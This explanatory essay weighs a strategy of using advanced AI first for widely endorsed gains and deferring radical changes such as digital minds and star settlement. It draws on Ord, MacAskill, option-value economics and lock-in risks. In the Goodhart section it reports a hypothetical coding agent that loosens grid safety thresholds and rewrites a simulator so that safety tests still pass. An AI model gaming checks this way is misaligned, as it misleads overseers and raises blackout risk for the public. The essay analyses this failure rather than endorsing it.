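# Securing familiar gains from advanced AI now and deferring radical change to later reflection

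## What does it mean to take the familiar gains first and leave radical change for later?

Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in every domain. If they succeed, people will have to choose what to do with it, and in what order. One strategy is to use advanced AI first for things that nearly everyone already wants, such as cures for disease and an end to poverty. People would hold off on changes whose value is still in doubt, such as redesigning human bodies and minds, creating large numbers of digital minds, and settling other star systems, until they have thought about them carefully.

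Suppose a world followed this plan until 2060. Doctors use therapies designed by AI systems to regrow neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, and electricity costs almost nothing. The same AI systems could run millions of conscious digital people, or build spacecraft to claim the nearest stars. Nobody does either, because governments have agreed to postpone both decisions and have said when they will revisit them.

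The medical part of this picture is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* once superintelligence guides research. He treats mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, as a more radical possibility that his argument does not need. Delaying settlement of other stars resembles a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill. In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested a rule against any settlement outside the solar system before 2100. Ships that leave later may never overtake those that left earlier, so the first departures could permanently determine who controls what. MacAskill thinks this is reasonably likely, but not certain.

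### The terms of the dispute

A familiar outcome is one that most people, knowing what it involves, already endorse, such as curing a cancer. The heads of AI companies mostly promise outcomes of this sort. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* surveys their statements and lists cured diseases, better mental health, prosperity and very good education. A radical change is one whose value is unsettled today. For example, nobody yet knows whether a trillion digital minds would live wonderful lives, suffer, or feel nothing at all. The distinction has little to do with technical difficulty. Regrowing a patient's lost neurons is beyond doctors today, but it would be a familiar outcome because hardly anyone would object to it.

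Deferral means deliberately postponing radical change, intending to decide on it later. MacAskill's rule on space settlement is an example, since people would consider in 2100 who may settle space and on what terms. A permanent ban would not count as deferral, and neither would a delay that happens only because the rockets are not ready.

The usual reason to defer radical change is fear of lock-in, in which a choice or process fixes important features of the future so firmly that nobody can change them afterwards. A constitution that gave one family absolute power, with obedient AI systems to enforce it, could have this effect. MacAskill contrasts such a document with the United States Constitution, which sets out procedures that leave room for free debate and amendment. He calls a decision that deliberately keeps a matter open a "lock-out", and he concedes that this too is a large decision.

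Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow. The dictatorship would also be a lock-in, which is why people who worry about existential risk or lock-in tend to worry about both.

How bad a delay is depends on whose lives count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which gives weight to the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which extends the same concern to everyone who might come to exist. (Many philosophers widen the person-affecting view to include people who will be born whatever anyone decides.) If the world postpones a cure for ageing by fifty years, most of today's adults will die waiting, which is a grave loss on either view. Postponing the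 settlement of the stars by fifty years does little harm on the person-affecting view, since few people alive now would have gone, but on the impersonal view it loses everyone who would have lived there in the meantime. Bostrom named this loss astronomical waste, and Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates it at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential for each year of delay.

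A person who cares only about existing people can quite easily accept a long delay in settling space. Delaying mind uploading is harder for them to accept, because if uploading would have saved the lives of existing people, postponing it harms those people as much as postponing a lifesaving drug would.

### Where the idea comes from

The second step of the strategy predates the current race to superintelligence. Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, proposed in *The Precipice* that humanity should proceed in three phases. It should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake a long reflection, in which people work out what kind of future they want. Humanity should start to achieve its potential only after that reflection.

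Security comes first because even a small risk adds up if it persists, as Ord explains in passages that *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, quotes. If people cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. A reflection planned to run for ten thousand years would have only a 37% chance of reaching its end (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90%. A constant risk could also be tolerable if it were tiny, such as the commentary's example of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Humanity's prospects depend on the total risk over all time, which Ord compares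 to a budget that each generation must spend sparingly.

For Ord, reaching security means preserving humanity's potential by dealing with the most pressing dangers, and protecting it by building institutions that will handle unforeseen ones. People could then take time to think. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord on the aim of the long reflection, which is to reach a final answer about which kind of future is best. People would look for the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allows that even convergence may be impossible, in which case the task would be to find the future that best reconciles the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies among them.

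MacAskill promoted the idea alongside Ord and describes it more vividly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier interview in which he imagines perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value. They already have far more technological power than people have now, but they refrain from moving to the stars. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the reflection relies less on debate and includes practical experiment. Different societies live in different ways, people move fairly freely between them, and their choices of where to live provide some evidence about which societies are better.

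Proposals for how long this reflection would take differ by a factor of several thousand. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry by the effective altruism community, lists them: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in 2018. These are guesses, as Ord says of his own figure. MacAskill defends the longer periods by comparing them with how long humanity may last. If that is a billion years, ten thousand years is a thousandth of one percent of it, equivalent to seven hours in an eighty-year life, and few people would think that too long to spend choosing how to live.

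Recent defenders of the long reflection expect AI to shorten it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Substack, argues that AI-assisted thinking could eventually achieve more in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand. It also says that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and that a thousand-year freeze on progress is untenable. If that is right, the proposal is mainly about reflecting before taking any irreversible step, and the number of years is its least important part.

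The two-step strategy for AI keeps that order, but where Ord begins with security, it begins with familiar gains. Some of those gains, such as a defence against engineered pandemics, would reduce the risk of extinction, but others, such as a cure for arthritis, would not. The AI systems that would produce them may also be the largest danger along the way. A defender of the strategy therefore has to show that taking the familiar gains first is compatible with putting safety first.

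### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea than the long reflection. His essay *Viatopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, uses the word viatopia for an intermediate stage in which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even though nobody there yet knows what that future would look like. The word means "by way of this place". He compares such a society to travellers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

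A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version of the essay defines viatopia precisely. If all the ways the future could go, as judged from today, are ranked from worst to best, an outcome at the 99.99th percentile is "best feasible". A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. For example, a society with a 60% chance of a future 90% as good as the best feasible one, and a 40% chance of a future worth nothing, qualifies because its expected value is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the best. A society certain to reach a future worth 40% of the best does not qualify, even if its members are content.

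MacAskill contrasts this aim with two others. The first is utopianism, which means deciding what the ideal society is and heading straight for it. He points out that utopian designs have usually looked terrible to later generations, and sees no reason why ours would fare better. Superintelligence could make the mistake permanent, because someone convinced of a single moral theory might build it into an AI system and hand over control. The second is fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, with no picture of where society should go. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly called it "protopianism". MacAskill sees much to like in this approach, but objects that it offers no way to rank the many huge problems that will come at once when superintelligence arrives. Someone who looks only at deaths from disease will want to hurry, and may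 give too little weight to the chance that haste leads to an AI takeover or a lasting tyranny.

The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take. MacAskill no longer wants to build a long wait into the concept, because with enough AI labour the reflection might take little calendar time. He also mentions arrangements that never require a common answer, such as Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where many communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave.

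Much of what MacAskill tentatively lists as part of a viatopia fits the two-step strategy, but only loosely. He names material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk, which are largely familiar goods that a society would want whatever its final aims. He also lists conditions for steering well, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible and helping people reflect on their values. Deferring radical change is a means to both. But by his definition, a society could be a viatopia without postponing anything, if its prospects were good enough. A stable dictatorship could also ban digital minds for a century without coming any closer to being one. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that avoiding lock-in to a very bad future may matter more than getting the near-term benefits quickly, so someone who agrees with him may sometimes have to delay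 the familiar gains too.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked whether the notion was a little vacuous, since it amounts to advising people to get to a place from which they can get to a good place. MacAskill granted that it is a framework for organising thought, but said it still leads to different recommendations from its two rivals. That seems fair, although the notion's value then depends mostly on the particular recommendations.

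### Pausing AI, limiting its use, postponing decisions

Taking the familiar gains first means limiting how AI is used and postponing decisions about the far future. Limits on use allow capable systems but restrict what people do with them, for instance by permitting drug design and forbidding the mass creation of digital minds. Postponing decisions leaves questions such as the ownership of other star systems formally open until a later date. The strategy does not require a pause in AI development, which sounds similar but means stopping or slowing the making of more capable systems. A pause that came too early would delay familiar gains such as cures for disease, because they depend on capable AI.

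The positions people hold show how separable these are. MacAskill wants no extrasolar settlement before 2100, yet he opposes the pauses on new training runs that campaigners now propose, partly because lagging and less careful companies would catch up with the leaders. He does favour slowing down later, when AI systems are carrying out AI research themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a presumably very long delay. Bostrom finds that, for many settings of his models, the best course for existing people is to move fast towards highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would be for making the system safer, not for deciding whether humanity should become digital.

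This approach requires both limits on use and a plan to revisit them. A limit can become a permanent ban, which is itself a form of lock-in, if there is no plan to revisit it. And if a decision is postponed with no limits in place, the first group to launch its ships or copy its minds would make that decision for everyone else.

Whether the combination is wise depends on four questions. The first is what people alive now, and those who might live later, would lose by waiting. The second is how much safer waiting would make people, given that they would remain exposed to every other danger in the meantime. The third is whether anyone could keep a postponement in place against those who would gain by breaking it, and end it when the time came. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, calls the long reflection "spectacularly bad". The fourth is whether people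 who take their time would reach better answers than people would today, as the plan assumes. MacAskill is himself unsure of this. He thinks large parts of humanity might converge on the same values after reflection, but also that eight billion people might end up with eight billion different views.

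## Why hold back changes that might turn out to be better?

Someone can believe that digital minds or settling other stars would probably be good and still want to wait. They may suspect that today's moral views contain serious mistakes, doubt that human judgment works well in situations far from anything people have experienced, or worry that some of these changes would be irreversible. All of these worries give some support to deferral, but some also count against leaving the world as it is.

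### Moral error

Most past societies did things that people now regard as monstrous, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams concludes that liberal Western societies today are probably doing something comparably bad without knowing it. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. They had made moral progress but had no way of telling how much remained. Williams sees no reason to think that the present generation has completed that progress.

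Williams also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose someone considers fifteen independent questions, on topics such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, and is 95% confident on each that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that they are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so they should think it more likely than not that at least one practice is a catastrophe. The 46% figure depends heavily on the judgments being independent. If they are all right or all wrong together, perhaps because they come from the same upbringing, the chance of being right about everything could be as high as 95%. Williams thinks 46% is too high, since a full list would be much longer and would include many questions with more than 5% doubt.

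Both arguments assume that there are moral facts a society can get wrong, and Williams says he is writing for people who believe this. Someone who doesn't could still worry that their society is acting against the values it would hold if it knew more. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad discuss another reason for doubt, which is that natural selection may have given humans some values that are poor guides to what is good.

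If present values contain a grave mistake, lock-in would preserve it. Williams's example is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of keeping the slave states in the Union. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, even with a later amendment. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might be wrong. A treaty that permanently classed digital minds as property, or permanently gave them the vote, would carry the same risk.

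However, the argument does not support simply waiting, because if a catastrophe is already under way, every year of delay prolongs it. Williams rejects the idea that a society could stay innocent by doing as little as possible, since it would neglect its duties to help others and would never learn enough to improve. He recommends institutions that can change course easily and faster intellectual progress, for which he would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war. For instance, legislatures could write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. His argument is a good reason to defer permanent choices, but it is also a reason to speed up most of the research and debate that would help people find their mistakes. A century-long ban on digital minds would fail Williams's standard if nobody studied them during that time.

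### Judgment outside familiar cases

People learn what "good" means from ordinary examples, on which rival moral theories mostly agree. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so for that stretch it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both think that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they had to decide what to do with all the matter in the universe, the utilitarian's theory might favour turning it into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, which the believer would find abominable.

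Alexander says this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it, because anyone who believes in objective moral facts can just do what is actually right. But it seems to be a problem for believers in objective moral facts too. They still have to find out what those facts are, and much of their evidence consists of judgments about the same familiar cases.

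A powerful AI system could make the problem worse by searching for extreme cases. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, and worries that even well-meaning AI systems could corrupt them by accident.

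Suppose a system examines a vast number of possible futures and picks the one that scores highest by people's current standards. Each score is the future's true value plus some independent error, so the top-scoring future tends to have a large error in its favour. If values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the chosen future's lead over a typical future is error, so it is worse than its score suggests but still good. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, almost all of the lead is error, and the chosen future may be hardly better than one picked at random.

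This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, lists four kinds of failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The bell-curve example is regressional, but the danger with radical change is mostly extremal, meaning that a measure that works over the usual range breaks down outside it. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), nobody can tell in advance where this breakdown will start for a general-purpose AI system, because human preferences have too many dimensions for any measure to capture them all.

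In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most developed version of the argument. They model an AI system that has thorough knowledge of its environment and chooses the course of action that scores best on an imperfect proxy for its designers' preferences. They compare it with a system that has no knowledge, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, the knowledgeable system does worse than the ignorant one unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list before reaching one the system can bring about. The number of outcomes could be in the millions or billions.

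Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the system can infer nothing about how good one outcome is from how good another is, which is plainly false of human values. They relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into clusters within which the system can generalise perfectly, and they argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous. A system that could also generalise between clusters might need far less, but they leave that case to later work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that not every stand-in measure becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always make real results worse.

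Marklund and colleagues also have a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designers can supply, optimising some stand-in goal to a limited degree usually improves on the starting point. This fits fairly well with using AI for familiar gains, where people can check the results against long experience, and holding back where they can't.

The fit is imperfect, though, because a familiar goal can be pursued by unfamiliar methods. In one of their examples, a utility company tells a coding agent to reduce power cuts and to keep passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass. Hardly anyone objects to fewer power cuts, but these changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A rule that allowed cures and forbade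 digital minds would not prevent this sort of failure unless it also limited how AI systems could pursue the cures.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists have a precise account of why irreversible decisions call for extra care. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year, studied cases like the development of a wilderness. Once someone has built on the land, the wilderness is gone. An owner who leaves it alone can still build later, and may know more by then. A calculation that compares only the average benefits of building and preserving misses this advantage. The missing amount is the option value of waiting. (Many economists call it quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning, to do with aversion to risk.)

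In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates the model with two periods. Let A be the later benefit of building and B the later benefit of preserving, both uncertain today. An owner who expects to learn nothing can only pick the option with the higher average benefit, which is worth max(E[A], E[B]), where E means the average over all possibilities. An owner who will learn the truth can pick the better option in each case, which is worth E[max(A, B)]. Option value is the second amount minus the first. It is never negative, since an owner can ignore what they learn. It is zero if the owner learns nothing, or if nothing they could learn would change their decision.

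Suppose a radical change, such as opening other star systems to settlement, is irreversible and has a 0.6 probability of turning out good (+100) and a 0.4 probability of turning out bad (−80). Not making the change is worth 0.

Suppose a change has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. If people wait until they know for certain whether the change is good, they will go ahead only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The difference of 32 is the expected harm they avoid by waiting.

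Waiting is unlikely to bring certainty, so suppose it produces a verdict that is right 75% of the time, whether the change is good or bad. The probability that the change is good and the verdict is favourable is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. The probability that the change is bad but the verdict is favourable is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. Going ahead after a favourable verdict therefore contributes 0.45 × 100 − 0.10 × 80, or 37. Going ahead after an unfavourable verdict would contribute 0.15 × 100 − 0.30 × 80, or −9, so people would reject the change and get 0. Waiting is worth 37 in total, 9 more than acting now.

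| What people learn by waiting | Expected value | Gain over acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a verdict no better than a coin toss) | 28 | 0 |
| A verdict that is right 60% of the time | 28 | 0 |
| A verdict that is right 75% of the time | 37 | 9 |
| The truth | 60 | 32 |

The verdict in the 60% row has no value, even though it is better than chance, because the change looks worthwhile even after an unfavourable verdict and people would go ahead either way. With these numbers, a verdict has value only if it is right more than about 65% of the time. A defender of deferral therefore needs reflection to be good enough to change minds, and whether it would be is a separate question.

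The table also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting. In the 75% case, acting now would be better if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 9, or if there were more than about a one in four chance that the wait would never end. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that people have waited, from the net value of waiting, which subtracts the losses from delay. If waiting for the truth reduces the payoff by 10, the learning is still worth 32, but waiting is worth only 22.

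*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions that must hold for option value to exist: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and people can learn more by waiting. Radical changes differ a good deal in how well they meet the second and third conditions. If people could easily reverse a change, they could try it and go back if they disliked it. And people may be able to learn some facts about a new way of life only by living it, in which case waiting would teach them little.

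Small trials might be better than waiting or going ahead in full. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions of option value theory need changing when an owner can develop land gradually instead of all at once. We might learn more from a small community of consenting digital people than from decades of debate, while leaving most of the larger decision open. That would work only if someone could keep the community small.

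Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may also be impossible to reverse. Similarly, if a beneficial change is delayed, people may die who might have lived longer with it. A decision about whether to wait has to account for the irreversible losses from waiting as well as those from acting.

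Few researchers have tried to measure option value, and their results vary. One study of Costa Rican forests, described in the OECD chapter, found that option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to price the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people valued the chance to learn for another year before committing at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Nobody has a comparable measurement for digital minds or space settlement, so the figures of 28, 37 and 60 illustrate the reasoning but don't measure the real stakes.

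### "No Easy Eutopia"

In the example, the change was more likely than not to be good. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that extremely good futures are a much narrower target than most people imagine. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. If people took all the familiar gains and stopped there, the result might look much like this.

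Moorhouse and MacAskill think that such a world could still miss most of what was possible, because one serious flaw might be enough, and the people living there might never notice it. They might treat digital beings as mere software, or ban something of enormous value because it seemed unnatural. They might also succeed in keeping typical early twenty-first-century values, and so miss the moral progress that longer reflection would have brought. Many such questions have no safe answer. If society gave digital beings full voting rights, for example, they could soon outnumber human voters and control most decisions, which on some moral views would lose nearly everything worthwhile.

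One way to model this is to calculate the value of the future by multiplying several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. Suppose a future scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth. Its average score is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.08. If all five scores are random, a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives has a value of about 0.034, while one in the top thousandth reaches 0.48. These results depend heavily on the choice to multiply. If the five scores were averaged instead, failing completely on one would lower the future's value by at most 0.2.

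Their more general argument goes through the main ways a moral theory could measure value. They count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Other theories put a ceiling on value that a much smaller civilisation could approach. But on the version they find most natural, which counts good and bad things separately, bad uses of as little as one part in 10²² of the available resources could keep a future from being mostly great. They find that a mostly great future is easy to reach on one kind of theory, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. They consider it implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance between vast goods and vast evils could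 then turn a worthless future into a eutopia.

A reader can object to how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. On their definition, saying that common-sense utopia is worth less than half of a eutopia means that a coin toss between eutopia and extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse that coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. A reply in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow, and allows that views which favour humanity continuing much as it is may still be defensible.

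If they are right, both sides of the dispute have a stronger case. Suppose the change in the earlier example is extremely good (+1,000) with probability 0.1 and bad (−80) with probability 0.9. Acting now is still worth 28, but waiting for the truth is now worth 100 instead of 60, and waiting for the 75% verdict is worth 57 instead of 37. A society that never changes still gets 0, so it now gives up 100 compared with perfect judgment, instead of 60. Anyone who thinks the target is narrow should therefore want people to reflect before acting, but also has even more reason than before to want that reflection to end in a decision.

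It is unclear how much risk a chance at eutopia would justify. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan with an ambitious one for someone unsure which moral theory is correct. The safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split between eutopia and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe plan is far better, slightly better or far worse, depending on how the theories are weighed against one another.

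### Is it only a preference for the present?

People who resist radical change may simply be attached to what they have. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one, and suspect that it explains much of the opposition to enhancing human beings.

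Bostrom and Ord propose a way of detecting status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that a safe method of raising human intelligence would make the world worse. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether lowering intelligence would make it better. Someone who thinks neither change would help is claiming that the present level is about the best available. Only a few levels on any scale can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one of them, and anyone who believes it is should explain why. There can be good reasons. Evolution may have tuned the trait, the transition may be too burdensome, or the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. A person altered drastically enough might also no longer be the same person, which matters to anyone who cares mainly about existing people.

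A second version of the test accounts for such reasons. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and that a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before it arrived. Almost nobody would add fresh poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that it's then hard to explain why using the therapy would have been wrong if there had never been any poison.

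The reversal test is a strong challenge to anyone who wants to defer moderate improvements in traits that vary by degree, such as intelligence or healthy lifespan. It has less force against the changes that defenders of deferral mostly have in mind. Bostrom and Ord limit the test to things that vary continuously, and say it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum. The test is also hard to apply to the first settlement of another star, since humanity has no interstellar settlements to give up.

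The test also leaves open when to make a change. It challenges people who think the present arrangement is best, but a defender of deferral can agree that it probably isn't. In the first worked example, the change has an expected value of 28, so a person free of status quo bias would prefer it to staying put forever. They would still do better to wait if waiting would get them the truth, or a verdict that is 75% reliable, at a small enough loss. They should be able to say what they hope to learn and which findings would persuade them to go ahead. If no finding would, they are refusing the change outright, and Bostrom and Ord's challenge applies to them.

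Some benefits may also be impossible to foresee before the change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, however long it debated. If people today are in a similar position, safe and modest improvements in human intelligence might be among the best aids to reflection, which would be a reason not to postpone them with other radical changes.

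## Which outcomes could go ahead at once, and which would have to wait?

Taking the familiar gains now and postponing radical change requires a way to tell them apart. Familiar outcomes are defined as those most people already endorse, knowing what they involve, so one test is whether an outcome has that endorsement. Another test, which reflects the fear of lock-in, is whether people could undo the outcome if they came to regret it. An outcome often passes one test and fails the other.

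Suppose biologists use AI to wipe out the parasites that cause malaria. Nearly everyone would approve, but the parasites would be hard to bring back. Now suppose a city lets an AI system set its budget for a year, after which residents vote on whether to continue. Many people would object, but they could end the trial. A rule based only on endorsement would allow the malaria campaign and forbid the budget trial, while a rule based only on reversibility would do the opposite.

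It makes more sense to use the tests together. Waiting has option value only if people are unsure whether a change is good and would find it hard to reverse. Wide endorsement is some evidence that a change is good, although Williams's examples show that a whole society can endorse something terrible. An outcome that passes either test could therefore reasonably go ahead, and one that fails both is a good candidate to defer.

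### Eight cases

The table applies both tests to eight outcomes, assuming the technology works as intended. The answers are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Outcome | Do most people endorse it? | Could people undo it? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing malaria | Yes | Drugs, yes; extinction of the parasites, probably not | Go ahead |
| Ending extreme poverty | Yes | Mostly, but not always the ownership arrangements that come with it | Go ahead, and watch who ends up owning what |
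| Much longer lives | Opinion is divided | A patient could stop treatment; a society would adjust slowly | Offer it to those who want it, with limits on terms of office |
| Heritable enhancement | Probably depends on the trait | Hard, because descendants inherit the change | Wait, except perhaps to prevent serious disease |
| Creating digital minds in large numbers | No, according to American surveys | Perhaps not without killing them | Wait |
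| Claiming resources in space | Most people have probably never thought about it | Hard, once owners can defend their claims | Wait, or allow small claims that expire |
| Handing political decisions to AI | Probably not | Only while people can still overrule it | Run small trials with an end date |
| An AI-backed world police | Perhaps its aims, but probably not its powers | Perhaps never | Wait, unless the danger is extreme |

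Malaria fails the second test in one respect, but this hardly matters, because so few people would ever want the parasites back. With longer lives, the answer depends on who is trying to undo the change. A patient who tires of a drug that slows ageing can stop taking it, but a country would struggle to remove judges and party leaders who had spent a century in office. (Longer lives also affect how much people alive today would lose by waiting.)

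Digital minds fail both tests. Switching off a program is easy, but if the program is a conscious person, doing so may amount to killing someone. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or otherwise morally significant AI systems by about 2035. It warns that people might mistreat AI systems that matter morally, much as they mistreat farm animals, or might make sacrifices for systems that feel nothing. Both mistakes could do grave harm and spread quickly, so once such systems exist in large numbers, there is no obviously cautious way to treat them. That is a reason to work out how to treat them before creating them.

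The world police is the most awkward case. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers the possibility that superintelligence will lead to a cheap "doomsday device". Preventing its use might require a monitoring system that could detect and stop anyone who tried to build one. Most people would presumably want somebody to do this, but they might not want an organisation so strong that nobody could ever abolish it. Holding back the other changes in the table might also require a similar organisation.

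Whether an outcome can go ahead at once can also depend on its scale. Cheap electricity is a familiar gain, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An outcome can also become harder to reverse over time. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can shape a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. A city that let AI write its budget could easily stop after one year, but after thirty it might have no officials left who knew how to write one.

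### How welcome gains could cause lock-in

A gain that everyone wants can permanently change who holds power. AI systems could probably let a government process applications the same day, which most people would welcome. But human officials can refuse a ruler's orders, and replacing them with AI could remove that check. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, even dictators now depend on supporters who may desert them. A dictator whose clerks, police and soldiers were all loyal AI systems would need almost no human supporters. Similarly, a surveillance system that could find a bioterrorist before an attack could also find every dissenter.

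If AI systems do most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. Accelerating growth could also turn a small lead into an enormous one. In a simple model of such growth from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²). Suppose country A is one period ahead of country B. At t = 1, A's economy is e^(2² − 1²) ≈ 20 times the size of B's. At t = 2, it is e^(3² − 2²) ≈ 150 times the size. If both economies instead grew at a steady rate, with size e^t, A's would always be about 2.7 times as large as B's.

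Extreme poverty could end in both countries while B lost nearly all its influence over what A did. The model leaves out trade, aid and imitation, which might help B catch up. But A could use its lead to secure its position, for example by buying up scarce minerals, filing huge numbers of patents, or building solar farms in space before anyone else.

AI systems may also pass on values. A free AI tutor for every child would be a familiar gain, but most of the world's children might use the same two or three tutors. If those tutors all treated the same view of animals or digital minds as settled, a generation could grow up believing it without the public ever having decided that they should. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggests that AI systems should at least nudge people to follow their better instincts, but somebody would still have to decide which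 instincts are better.

The same essay suggests that ordinary commercial law could have lasting effects. It predicts that governments will soon give AI systems some rights, such as the right to make contracts, simply because this would be useful. Those early decisions could become precedents for a future in which almost all beings are digital.

None of this makes lock-in certain. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether several long-lived institutions with conflicting values would compete, and so keep values evolving. They might, but competition would favour the values that help an institution survive, which need not be good.

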